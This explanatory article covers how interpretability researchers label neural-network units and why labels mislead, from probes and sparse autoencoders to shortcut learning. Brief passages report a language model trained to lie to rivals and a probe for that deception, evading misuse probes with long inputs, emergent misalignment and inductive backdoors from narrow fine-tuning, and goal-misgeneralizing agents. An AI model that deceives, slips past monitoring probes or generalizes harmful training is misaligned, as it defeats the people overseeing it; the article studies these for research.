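# How researchers infer what a neural-network unit represents from limited examples

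## What units, features and labels are

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, gives one number for each sentence the model reads. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences with the highest numbers from different datasets. Those from one dataset were questions about what songs mean, and those from another began with a date. Each list on its own suggests a label for the neuron, but the two labels are unrelated.

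Naming the parts of a network from examples is a large part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers run a network on a collection of inputs, pick out the ones that some internal part responds to most strongly, and write down what those inputs have in common. But the examples in any short list have many things in common. The sentences about songs are also questions, contain titles in quotation marks, and all come from one question-and-answer website. It is hard to work out which of these things, if any, the neuron responds to, and so to predict how it will respond to a new sentence.

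### Units and directions

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. It turns the input, such as a text or an image, into a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list determines the output. The calculation depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit the training examples. Nobody designs the intermediate steps, so researchers don't know in advance what the numbers in the middle layers represent.

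A unit is an internal component of a network that responds to each input with a single number, called its activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers in a layer. The most familiar unit is the neuron, which is one position in that list. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function from the network's input to a single number. This definition includes combinations of neurons, which matter because a network may not represent each property with its own neuron.

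A direction is a set of fixed weights, one for each neuron in a layer. Its activation is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. If a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 5, the direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 has the activation 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The name comes from geometry, since a layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the weights define a line through that space.

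Much current research assumes that networks represent properties as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". They also proposed a reason why directions might not line up with neurons. Under their superposition hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction almost at right angles to the others, which causes a little interference between them. They showed this in small networks trained on artificial data, but researchers now dispute how far it happens in large language models.

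### Features, and two ways of finding them

A feature is a unit or direction that researchers take to represent some property of the input. Its label is the short description they give it, such as "song titles" or "deception". Calling something a feature is a hypothesis that it represents some property, and the label specifies which one.

Some features are individual neurons that a researcher examined, and others are found with tools built for that purpose. One of the oldest such tools is the probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal representations. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects honest and deceptive texts, runs the network on all of them, records the activations in one layer, and fits a simple classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier is usually linear, meaning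 it computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. Its weights are then a direction in the sense above.

A sparse autoencoder starts without any property in mind. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of one layer of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's list of activations, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction, and each f(x) is the activation of the corresponding feature. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and large totals of the f values, so most f values are zero on any one input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. They trained on activations from 8 billion data points and studied one list of 4,096 features in detail.

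Probes and sparse autoencoders are open to mistakes at different stages. With a probe, the researcher chooses the name first, and it can be wrong if the labelled examples also differ in some other property. A sparse autoencoder finds unnamed directions, which a person or a language model then names by reading examples that activate them.

### The representing state and the represented property

Researchers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which treats features as parts of the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of dogs. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, such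 as the colour red or a dog's snout, though one definition they consider identifies features with neurons in sufficiently large models.

Philosophers commonly distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents in the world or in the input. For example, a neuron is a vehicle, and its content could be the property of being a curve or of being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Using "feature" for the internal state and "property" for what it represents reduces confusion.

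The distinction also separates the question of where a direction is from the question of what it represents, and the two need different evidence. A researcher can locate a direction exactly and still not know what it represents. Williams and colleagues use terms from the philosophy of mind to ask what makes a state represent cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. The disjunction problem, an old version of this question, is to explain why a state that both As and Bs set off should mean "A", so that its responses to Bs are errors, when it could equally mean "A or B".

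### Two limited samples

The training distribution is the range of inputs a network learned from and how often each kind appeared. The probing set is the set of inputs a researcher later shows the trained network to find or label a feature. Both are small samples of what the network could receive, and each can mislead researchers in a different way.

The training distribution shapes the feature itself. Suppose every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow. A unit that responds to snow then works as well during training as one that responds to wolves. If a researcher labels the snow unit "wolf", the error comes from a coincidence in the training data.

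A poor probing set can produce a wrong label even when the feature is orderly. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons in an image network trained to recognise kinds of scene. They did this twice with the same automatic method, using a different collection of annotated images each time. Sixty neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. The network had not changed between runs, so the difference must come from the images. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one collection and 0.5% of those in the other.

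Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing sets that resemble the network's training data. This helps with rare and odd images, but it can't show whether the unit responds to wolves or to snow, because a probing set drawn from the same photographs will also have snow under every wolf. To find out, researchers have to show the network a combination missing from its training data, such as a wolf without snow.

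### Four ways a label can go wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to show how a label can be too narrow or too broad. A probing set holds six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". Two fractions measure how well any proposed label fits.

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron |
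|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

The label "dog" is too narrow for the feature because the cat also activates it, and the label "animal" is too broad because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo do not. Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the neuron can catch the first mistake but not the second, because "animal" gets a perfect score when all of those pictures show animals.

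Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features respond to a narrower range of texts than their examples suggest. For instance, a feature whose activating texts are all harmful requests may still fail to activate on most harmful requests. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated it, had the model write ten more of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it, so bad imitations do not explain the failures.

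A neuron can fail to respond to inputs that fit its label and also respond to inputs that don't. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week". The neuron responded in a sentence about a class on Wednesday evenings, but it did not respond to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

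The wolf and the snow illustrate another kind of error, in which a feature tracks a property correlated with the one in its label. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives another example, a "truth" probe. In the paper's game, a language model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with allies and always opposite with rivals, so a probe fitted only on ally trials is identical whether it is labelled a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. For a model that had learned to lie to every rival, this probe ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.006, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000, so the information was still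 present, though the prompt states the bit and these probes may have read only a stored copy of it. A prescribed-answer probe would produce the backwards ranking, but so would a probe that tracks the model's own answer, since this model always gave the prescribed answer to rivals.

Finally, a feature may respond to several unrelated things, so that any single label describes at best some of them. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. For some years many researchers thought such neurons were typical in language models, and this was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders.

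Recent work disputes that. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix concepts instead extend one theme. For example, a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John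 the Ripper and for the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

The number of neurons that count as mixtures therefore depends partly on the judgment of the person counting. Cammarata grants that the 90% figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one regards as a single thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, make the same point about the choice of concepts. The other three errors depend less on such judgments, because each involves inputs for which the label makes the wrong prediction.

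### Labels as predictions

People rely on labels for inputs that nobody has checked. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons based partly on automated descriptions and the passages that activated them most strongly, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google runs probes in public versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs had trouble when inputs went from short to long. A probe labelled "cyberattack" is of limited use if an attacker can get past it by pasting in a long document first.

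Treating a label as a prediction also lets researchers grade it. Huang and colleagues graded 300 neuron labels that GPT-4 had written and that had scored well on an earlier automatic test. On average, 64% of the test strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label. Labels have improved since. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons before describing them, and a language model given only the description could then distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

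Comparison with random text is a weak test, though. The label "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded to every state in the Rocky Mountains, because few random passages mention any of them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous forum writer testingthewaters (2026) raised the related worry that the value of these labels depends on which documents were used to produce them, and that the inputs that matter most for safety are often unlike ordinary documents. The writer asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must pick up from the prompt itself, and on prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

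## What training leaves undecided about a unit

In the example of the wolves on snow, a wolf unit and a snow unit would give the same errors on the training photographs, so training cannot favour one over the other. Which one the network learns depends on other things, such as its initial weights and how easily it can extract each property from the pixels.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data and still differ on new data. The network's built-in tendencies and chance determine which one training finds. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) describes a case where colour and shape predict the right answer equally well, so one classifier can be perfect using only colour and another using only shape. The paper's method trains a second classifier to disagree with the first on unlabelled examples.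 If the first uses colour, the second provably uses shape, but only if the unlabelled examples include objects whose colour and shape conflict.

### A worked example with colour and shape

A unit with two inputs is enough to show how training picks one property over another. Its activation is

a = w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape

Red is coded +3 and blue −3, while round is coded +1 and square −1. The training set contains only red balls (+3, +1) and blue cubes (−3, −1). The unit should output 10 for the balls and −10 for the cubes.

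Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. If the unit's output for a red ball falls short by an amount e, and η is the step size, then

change in w₁ = η × e × 3

change in w₂ = η × e × 1

For a blue cube, the error and both inputs have the opposite sign, so the weight changes are the same. Every step therefore adds some multiple of (3, 1) to the weights. If they start at zero, they stay in a 3-to-1 ratio, and training stops at (3, 1), where a red ball scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10.

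A red cube (+3, −1) did not appear in training. It scores 3 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 8, almost as much as a red ball, so the unit responds mainly to colour. But the training data did not favour colour over shape, since any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit the data perfectly.

| Weights (colour, shape) | Red ball (+3, +1) | Red cube (+3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2, 4 | 10 | 2 |
| 1, 7 | 10 | −4 |
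| 0, 10 | 10 | −10 |

Training from zero reaches the solution in the first row because it is the closest one to the starting point. If the weights start at (−2, 6) instead, the same steps lead to (1, 7), and the unit follows shape.

When both weights start at zero, the unit follows colour only because colour is coded with larger numbers. If both properties are coded as +1 and −1, each training step changes the two weights equally. The weights end up at (5, 5) and a red cube scores 0, so the unit follows neither property.

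Suppose the unit also has a third input for size, which is 0 for every training object. The change in its weight is η × e × 0, so the weight keeps its starting value however long training lasts. If that value is −4, a red ball with size +3 scores 10 − 12 = −2, and the unit groups it with the blue cubes, which no training example could have revealed.

Objects with conflicting properties remove the ambiguity. If the training set includes red cubes that should score −10, the weights must also satisfy 3w₁ − w₂ = −10, and only (0, 10) satisfies both equations. In this simple case, even a few red cubes are enough if training runs long enough.

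### Why more data of the same kind may not help

More red balls and blue cubes would not help, because they all fit both readings. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to rules that agree only approximately. They ask whether data from the training window, the range of inputs that the training data cover, can identify the rule that holds outside it.

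Aguilar and colleagues' first example is the sine function. A certain polynomial stays very close to it between −π and π, but the two separate quickly beyond π. The researchers trained a network on sine values between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. Its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside. An identical network given sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. It did better because its inputs built in a repeating pattern. If the polynomial had been the true rule, that pattern would have been wrong, and the network's predictions outside the training range would have been off by 99.8%.

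Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on what any test can do with data from the window alone. Let ε be the typical gap between two candidate rules inside the window, σ the size of the random noise in the data, and n the number of examples. Whatever the test, there is at least one of the two rules that it correctly identifies with a probability of at most

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is one half at zero and approaches 1 for large values. For example, with a gap of 0.01, noise of 0.1 and 100 examples, the limit is Φ(0.5), or about 69%. With 10,000 examples it is above 99.9%, so a large enough sample may separate two rules that differ slightly. But if the rules agree exactly, as colour and shape do in the worked example, ε is zero and the limit is 50% for any number of examples. It also applies to held-out data, the examples that researchers set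 aside to check a network, if these come from the same window.

Examples from just outside the window can distinguish the two rules. If the rules diverge at a rate r beyond the boundary, examples spread over a strip of width √3 × ε / r are on average at least as informative as examples from inside the window, and examples from a wider strip are more informative. These results apply to a network's outputs. Training constrains a unit in a middle layer even less, because later weights can compensate for many differences in how the unit responds.

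### Training variety and interpretable features

Hilton and colleagues (2020) tested how variety in the training data affects the features researchers find. They used CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and must avoid enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level, which is the only reward. They trained a network to choose actions from the screen image and to estimate its chance of completing the level.

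The researchers looked for features by finding combinations of channels in a layer and examining the screens that activated each combination most strongly. A channel is a set of units that apply the same calculation at different places in the image. In the third of five image-processing layers, they labelled features "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left", and they later checked some of these labels by editing the network's weights. Features in other layers were much harder to interpret. The third layer mostly located objects, and the game varied the positions of objects between levels. The game's visual patterns varied much less, and the lower layers seemed to have memorised particular arrangements of colour.

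Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as the level of whole objects, "if and only if" its training data vary enough at that level. They included "only if" because a network trained on uniform data can do well by memorising details, and does not need features that also work on new inputs. They held the "if" part less strictly, because variety in a property does not help if the property is irrelevant to the task, but they expected it to be true very often.

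To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, with two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features in each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They checked whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense. The table gives the results for both networks at each number of levels, rounded to whole percentages.

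| Training levels | Features interpretable, first rater | Features interpretable, second rater | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53%, 15% | 9%, 4% | 62%, 64% |
| 300 | 23%, 14% | 9%, 6% | 67%, 68% |
| 1,000 | 11%, 15% | 10%, 21% | 75%, 73% |
| 3,000 | 45%, 24% | 26%, 45% | 90%, 90% |
| 10,000 | 90%, 54% | 56%, 73% | 98%, 97% |
| 30,000 | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% | 99%, 99% |
| 100,000 | 91%, 96% | 70%, 78% | 99%, 99% |

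All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so their training scores did not reveal these differences. The networks trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and their features focused on irrelevant objects in the background.

The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive but weak. For one network trained on 100 levels, the first rater judged 53% of the features interpretable and the second 9%. The raters could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a network that has memorised its levels produces smoother estimates of success. They stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. Hilton and colleagues called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the networks got better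 at unseen levels, but the average share of interpretable features fell from 20% to 14%.

Training data can vary in some respects and still leave other ambiguities unresolved. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, whether there are 100 levels or 100,000. Suppose, in an example from Hilton and colleagues, that the estimate of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, with much the same effect. A researcher who looked at the wall's contribution would take the wall as a sign of success in the first network and of failure in the second.

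### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents, meaning networks that choose actions, on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end. They had learned something closer to "go to the end of the level" than to "get the coin".

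An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and suggests that the small difference may arise because the standard agent avoids hazards better. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent's average reward barely changed.

Shah and colleagues also varied how far from the end the coin could appear during training. Placing it at random within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to get coins anywhere in the level. As with the earlier point about data just outside the training window, a little variation near the end made the two goals lead to different results. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of levels with a randomly placed coin and found a large improvement at only 2%.

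Some tasks need more variation than others before a model stops relying on an object's usual location. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a larger region around that corner, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. *CaPtain* (2026) describes a similar problem in robot control. In the original training scenes, each object's position varied by only about 1.4 centimetres, and the models learned to infer positions from the task. Replacing the camera image did not change the probability they assigned to their predicted positions. When positions varied by about 15 centimetres and training also included a wider mix of tasks and changes in lighting and materials, the predicted positions came to depend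 on the image.

These experiments show which property guides an agent's behaviour, but its individual units may represent something else. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun network that chooses actions and the part that estimates success had learned different substitutes for the coin. They also tested the network published by Hilton and colleagues, which has a "coin" feature, on levels where the coin had been moved. That agent also ran past the coin, although the levels came from a slightly different version of the game. The feature could therefore respond to coins in ordinary levels without making the agent seek them when they are moved.

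### Which of two correlated properties a network learns

A shortcut is a property that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Networks often learn shortcuts instead of the intended property. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules before complicated ones. In a 2020 experiment, Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of a handwritten 0 to pictures of cars, and pictures of a 1 to pictures of trucks, so that either half was enough to classify the image. Their networks relied entirely on the digit, so changing the vehicle had no effect on the answer.

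In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a property's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They raised availability by multiplying a property's values by a constant, much as the worked example codes colour as 3 and shape as 1. When two properties were equally reliable, networks relied more on the amplified one. When the amplification was strong enough, they relied too heavily on a property that was right 85% of the time, at the expense of one that was right 90% of the time. In images, a larger object had the same advantage over a smaller one.

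Networks without nonlinear steps were relatively free of this bias, which limits what we can learn from the worked example. The linear unit in that example follows colour because colour and shape never conflict, and training it on a few objects whose colour and shape conflict would correct it. Hermann and colleagues found that adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced a bias even when the properties sometimes conflicted, and that the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

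Linear networks can also favour shortcuts, according to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They studied training data that fall into clusters, such as a large cluster of waterbirds over water and a small one of waterbirds over land. In a simplified case, the weight the trained network gives to the direction of a cluster has the size

πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its distance from the origin and σ² is the spread of examples within clusters. If the spread is close to zero, π cancels out and the size of the cluster does not matter. With m = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. Hermann and colleagues had assumed a small spread in their theoretical analysis. Real images vary a great deal, so a few counterexamples may correct a real network less completely than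 they correct the two-input unit.

The amount of training data also affects which rule is learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to correct its errors, which grow with the number of examples. A simple but unreliable rule therefore gives the shorter description of a small dataset, and a complicated but accurate rule gives the shorter description of a large one. For example, if a rule based on shape takes 9,000 more bits to state than one based on colour but saves 0.1 bits per example, it gives the shorter description once there are more than 90,000 examples.

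They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, where the network had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5. As the amount of data increased, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape, close to the point the theory predicted. In another version, a complicated watermark was even more informative than the shape. Networks with enough data switched from the shape to the watermark, which made them less reliable on images where the watermark no longer matched the correct answer. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory gives no reason to expect a switch when two properties are perfectly correlated, because both rules encode the data equally well and the rule that takes fewer bits to state keeps its advantage however much data is added.

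However, Marty and colleagues estimated how much information it takes to state a rule from how quickly a network learns it, so their theory doesn't explain why one property is simpler than another. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several competing definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes and the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. The preference also seems to vary with the type of network. In Paren's experiments, transformers, the type used in most language models, coped better than plain layered networks with unreliable properties but worse with complicated ones. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and were trained with different settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

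### When neither name fits

Asking whether a network prefers colour or shape assumes that these are the properties it separates. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests they had learned colour. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment in a simpler maze, training more than 1,000 agents in all. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem.

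A yellow object on a screen is bright in both the red and green channels of the image, so an agent can find it using either. Agents that relied on green would also go to a green line, which could look like a preference for shape. Which channel an agent relied on varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the training levels. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only about half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channels did not explain everything. Still, "yellow" and "line" were both poor labels for what many of these agents had learned.

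A similar problem affects a well-known claim about image networks. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and found that networks usually classified them by texture and people by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that these textures also carried colour and small pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object. They removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. With a newer training method, a network kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled images. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial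 images more on texture, so the preference depends on the data as well as on the type of network.

A network may also represent a property that doesn't affect its answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the strongest components inside networks trained on the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, and finds that the networks generally pick up information about the vehicles. A network whose answers depend only on digits could therefore contain a unit that responds to trucks, and testing the answers alone would miss it.

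### Narrow training in language models

The same ambiguity arises when researchers fine-tune a language model, or train it further on a small, specialised set of examples. A set of harmful answers on one subject fits both the rule "give harmful answers on this subject" and the rule "give harmful answers". *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the broad one is more stable and efficient. A summary of the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, explains that the researchers obtained the narrow version by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the broad version.

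Other properties besides harm also spread in this way. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on a small set of bird names used in the 19th century but not today. The models then behaved more generally as if it were the 19th century. The names fit both "use old names for birds" and "write as someone would have in the 19th century", and the models had learned about the period before fine-tuning.

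Researchers still disagree about how reliably models learn the broad rule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced broad misbehaviour through narrow training, but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. At first, a few good examples seemed to remove the misbehaviour almost immediately. Much of this effect came from differences in response length, which was a confounder, a property that went along with the intended one in the training examples. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

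## Labelling a unit from the inputs that excite it most

Researchers usually label a unit from its top-activating examples, the inputs in a probing set that activate it most. They run the network on every input in the set and record the unit's activation. With text, the unit has a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word), so researchers often score a passage by its highest activation. They then sort the inputs from highest to lowest activation, look at the first ten or twenty, and write down what these have in common.

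The top examples show very little of the unit's behaviour. Suppose a probing set has 100,000 passages and the unit is active on 3,000 of them. Someone who reads the top ten has seen 0.3% of the passages that activate the unit, all from the strongest end, and none of the 97,000 that leave it inactive. A different probing set may also produce a different top ten, as it did for BERT's neuron 221.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people learn from top examples. For 767 units from nine image networks, they showed crowd workers the nine images that activated a unit most and the nine that activated it least, then asked which of two further images activated it more. When the two further images also came from the extremes, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.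 The researchers then used less extreme images for two of the networks, and accuracy fell sharply even when they went only to the 99th percentile of the unit's activations.

The activations tapered off smoothly below the top, with no separate cluster of very strong ones. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore expected the units to behave similarly at both levels. But the activations could also taper smoothly if the weaker ones came from a second property that the top nine images did not show.

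### Matching a unit to annotated images

Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the person reading examples with a comparison against annotated images. In these images, people have marked which pixels show a lamp, grass, the colour red and so on. A channel in an image network has an activation at each place in the image, so researchers can map where it is active. The method keeps the places where the activation is in the channel's top 0.5% and compares them with each annotated property:

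overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

If the active region covers 400 pixels, the lamps cover 500, and 300 pixels are in both, the overlap is 300 / 600 = 0.5. The channel gets the label with the largest overlap. Bau and colleagues accepted a label once the overlap passed 0.04, so a channel could count as a lamp detector even if most of its active region lay outside the lamps.

Unlike a list of top examples, this calculation penalises labels that are too broad, such as "animal" for a channel that responds only to dogs. However, the method can only choose among properties that someone has annotated, and it ignores activations below the top 0.5%. It also has difficulty distinguishing properties that occupy the same pixels, such as "wolf" and "grey fur" in a collection where all the wolves are grey and nothing else is. The labels also depend on the choice of images, as Ramaswamy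 and colleagues found when they labelled the same neurons with two collections.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, added a check for this kind of error. After matching sparse autoencoder features to properties that people had annotated, they tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. For example, if a feature represents the colour of a bird's wing, changing only that colour should change the feature's activation. They found that autoencoders with very many features could do worse on this test, and moderately sized ones did best.

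### Synthesising an input

Feature visualisation generates an image that excites the unit, instead of selecting one from a probing set. It starts from random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats both steps many times. Without constraints, the result is often a noisy pattern that people cannot interpret, so researchers shift and rotate the image during the process to favour patterns that still excite the unit after such changes.

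A synthetic image can separate properties that always occur together in photographs. If the image for a supposed wolf unit shows snow and no wolf, the label is probably wrong. But the image shows only an extreme case, which may not resemble any input the network receives in use. It also doesn't show which ordinary images activate the unit moderately. Zimmermann and colleagues found that synthetic images helped people less than natural top examples in every network where they compared the two. When the researchers made the task slightly harder, people who had seen only synthetic images did little better than guessing.

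### How much ten agreeing examples show

Suppose a unit's ten top-activating images all show golden retrievers. The probing set has 2,000 pictures of dogs, 200 of which show golden retrievers. The unit might respond only to golden retrievers or to all dogs.

The size principle gives one way to weigh these possibilities. It comes from the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's Bayesian account of how people learn a concept from a few examples. If someone picks examples at random from a concept that covers N items, each item has a probability of 1/N. The probability of a particular series of n examples, allowing repeats, is therefore (1/N)ⁿ. Ten golden retrievers favour the narrow concept by

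(1/200)¹⁰ / (1/2,000)¹⁰ = 10¹⁰

or ten billion to one. The principle explains why a child who hears the same word for three Dalmatians may take it to mean "Dalmatian", since three random dogs would rarely all be Dalmatians.

But the researcher picked these images because they excite the unit most, not at random. Suppose the unit responds to all dogs, but most strongly to golden retrievers. Its top ten images would then certainly all be golden retrievers, just as they would if it responded only to golden retrievers. The observed list has a probability of 1 under both readings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the ten examples do not support one reading over the other.

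The strength of the evidence depends on how likely a dog unit is to produce the same list:

| How the ten images were picked | Chance that a dog unit gives ten golden retrievers | Ratio in favour of "golden retriever" |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all images that activate the unit | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ |
| Highest activations, if half of the dog unit's strongest images are golden retrievers | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 |
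| Highest activations, if golden retrievers always excite it most | 1 | 1 |

The researcher does not know in advance which of the last two rows applies, which limits what they can conclude from the list. Suppose one dog unit in ten ranks golden retrievers above all other breeds. A dog unit picked at random then has at least a 10% chance of producing this list, so the evidence for "golden retriever" over "dog" is at most 10 to 1. Reading further down the ranking does not raise that limit until the 200 golden retrievers run out. Three images picked at random from everything that activates the unit would give stronger evidence if all three showed golden retrievers, since a dog unit's three images would include another breed 99.9% of the time.

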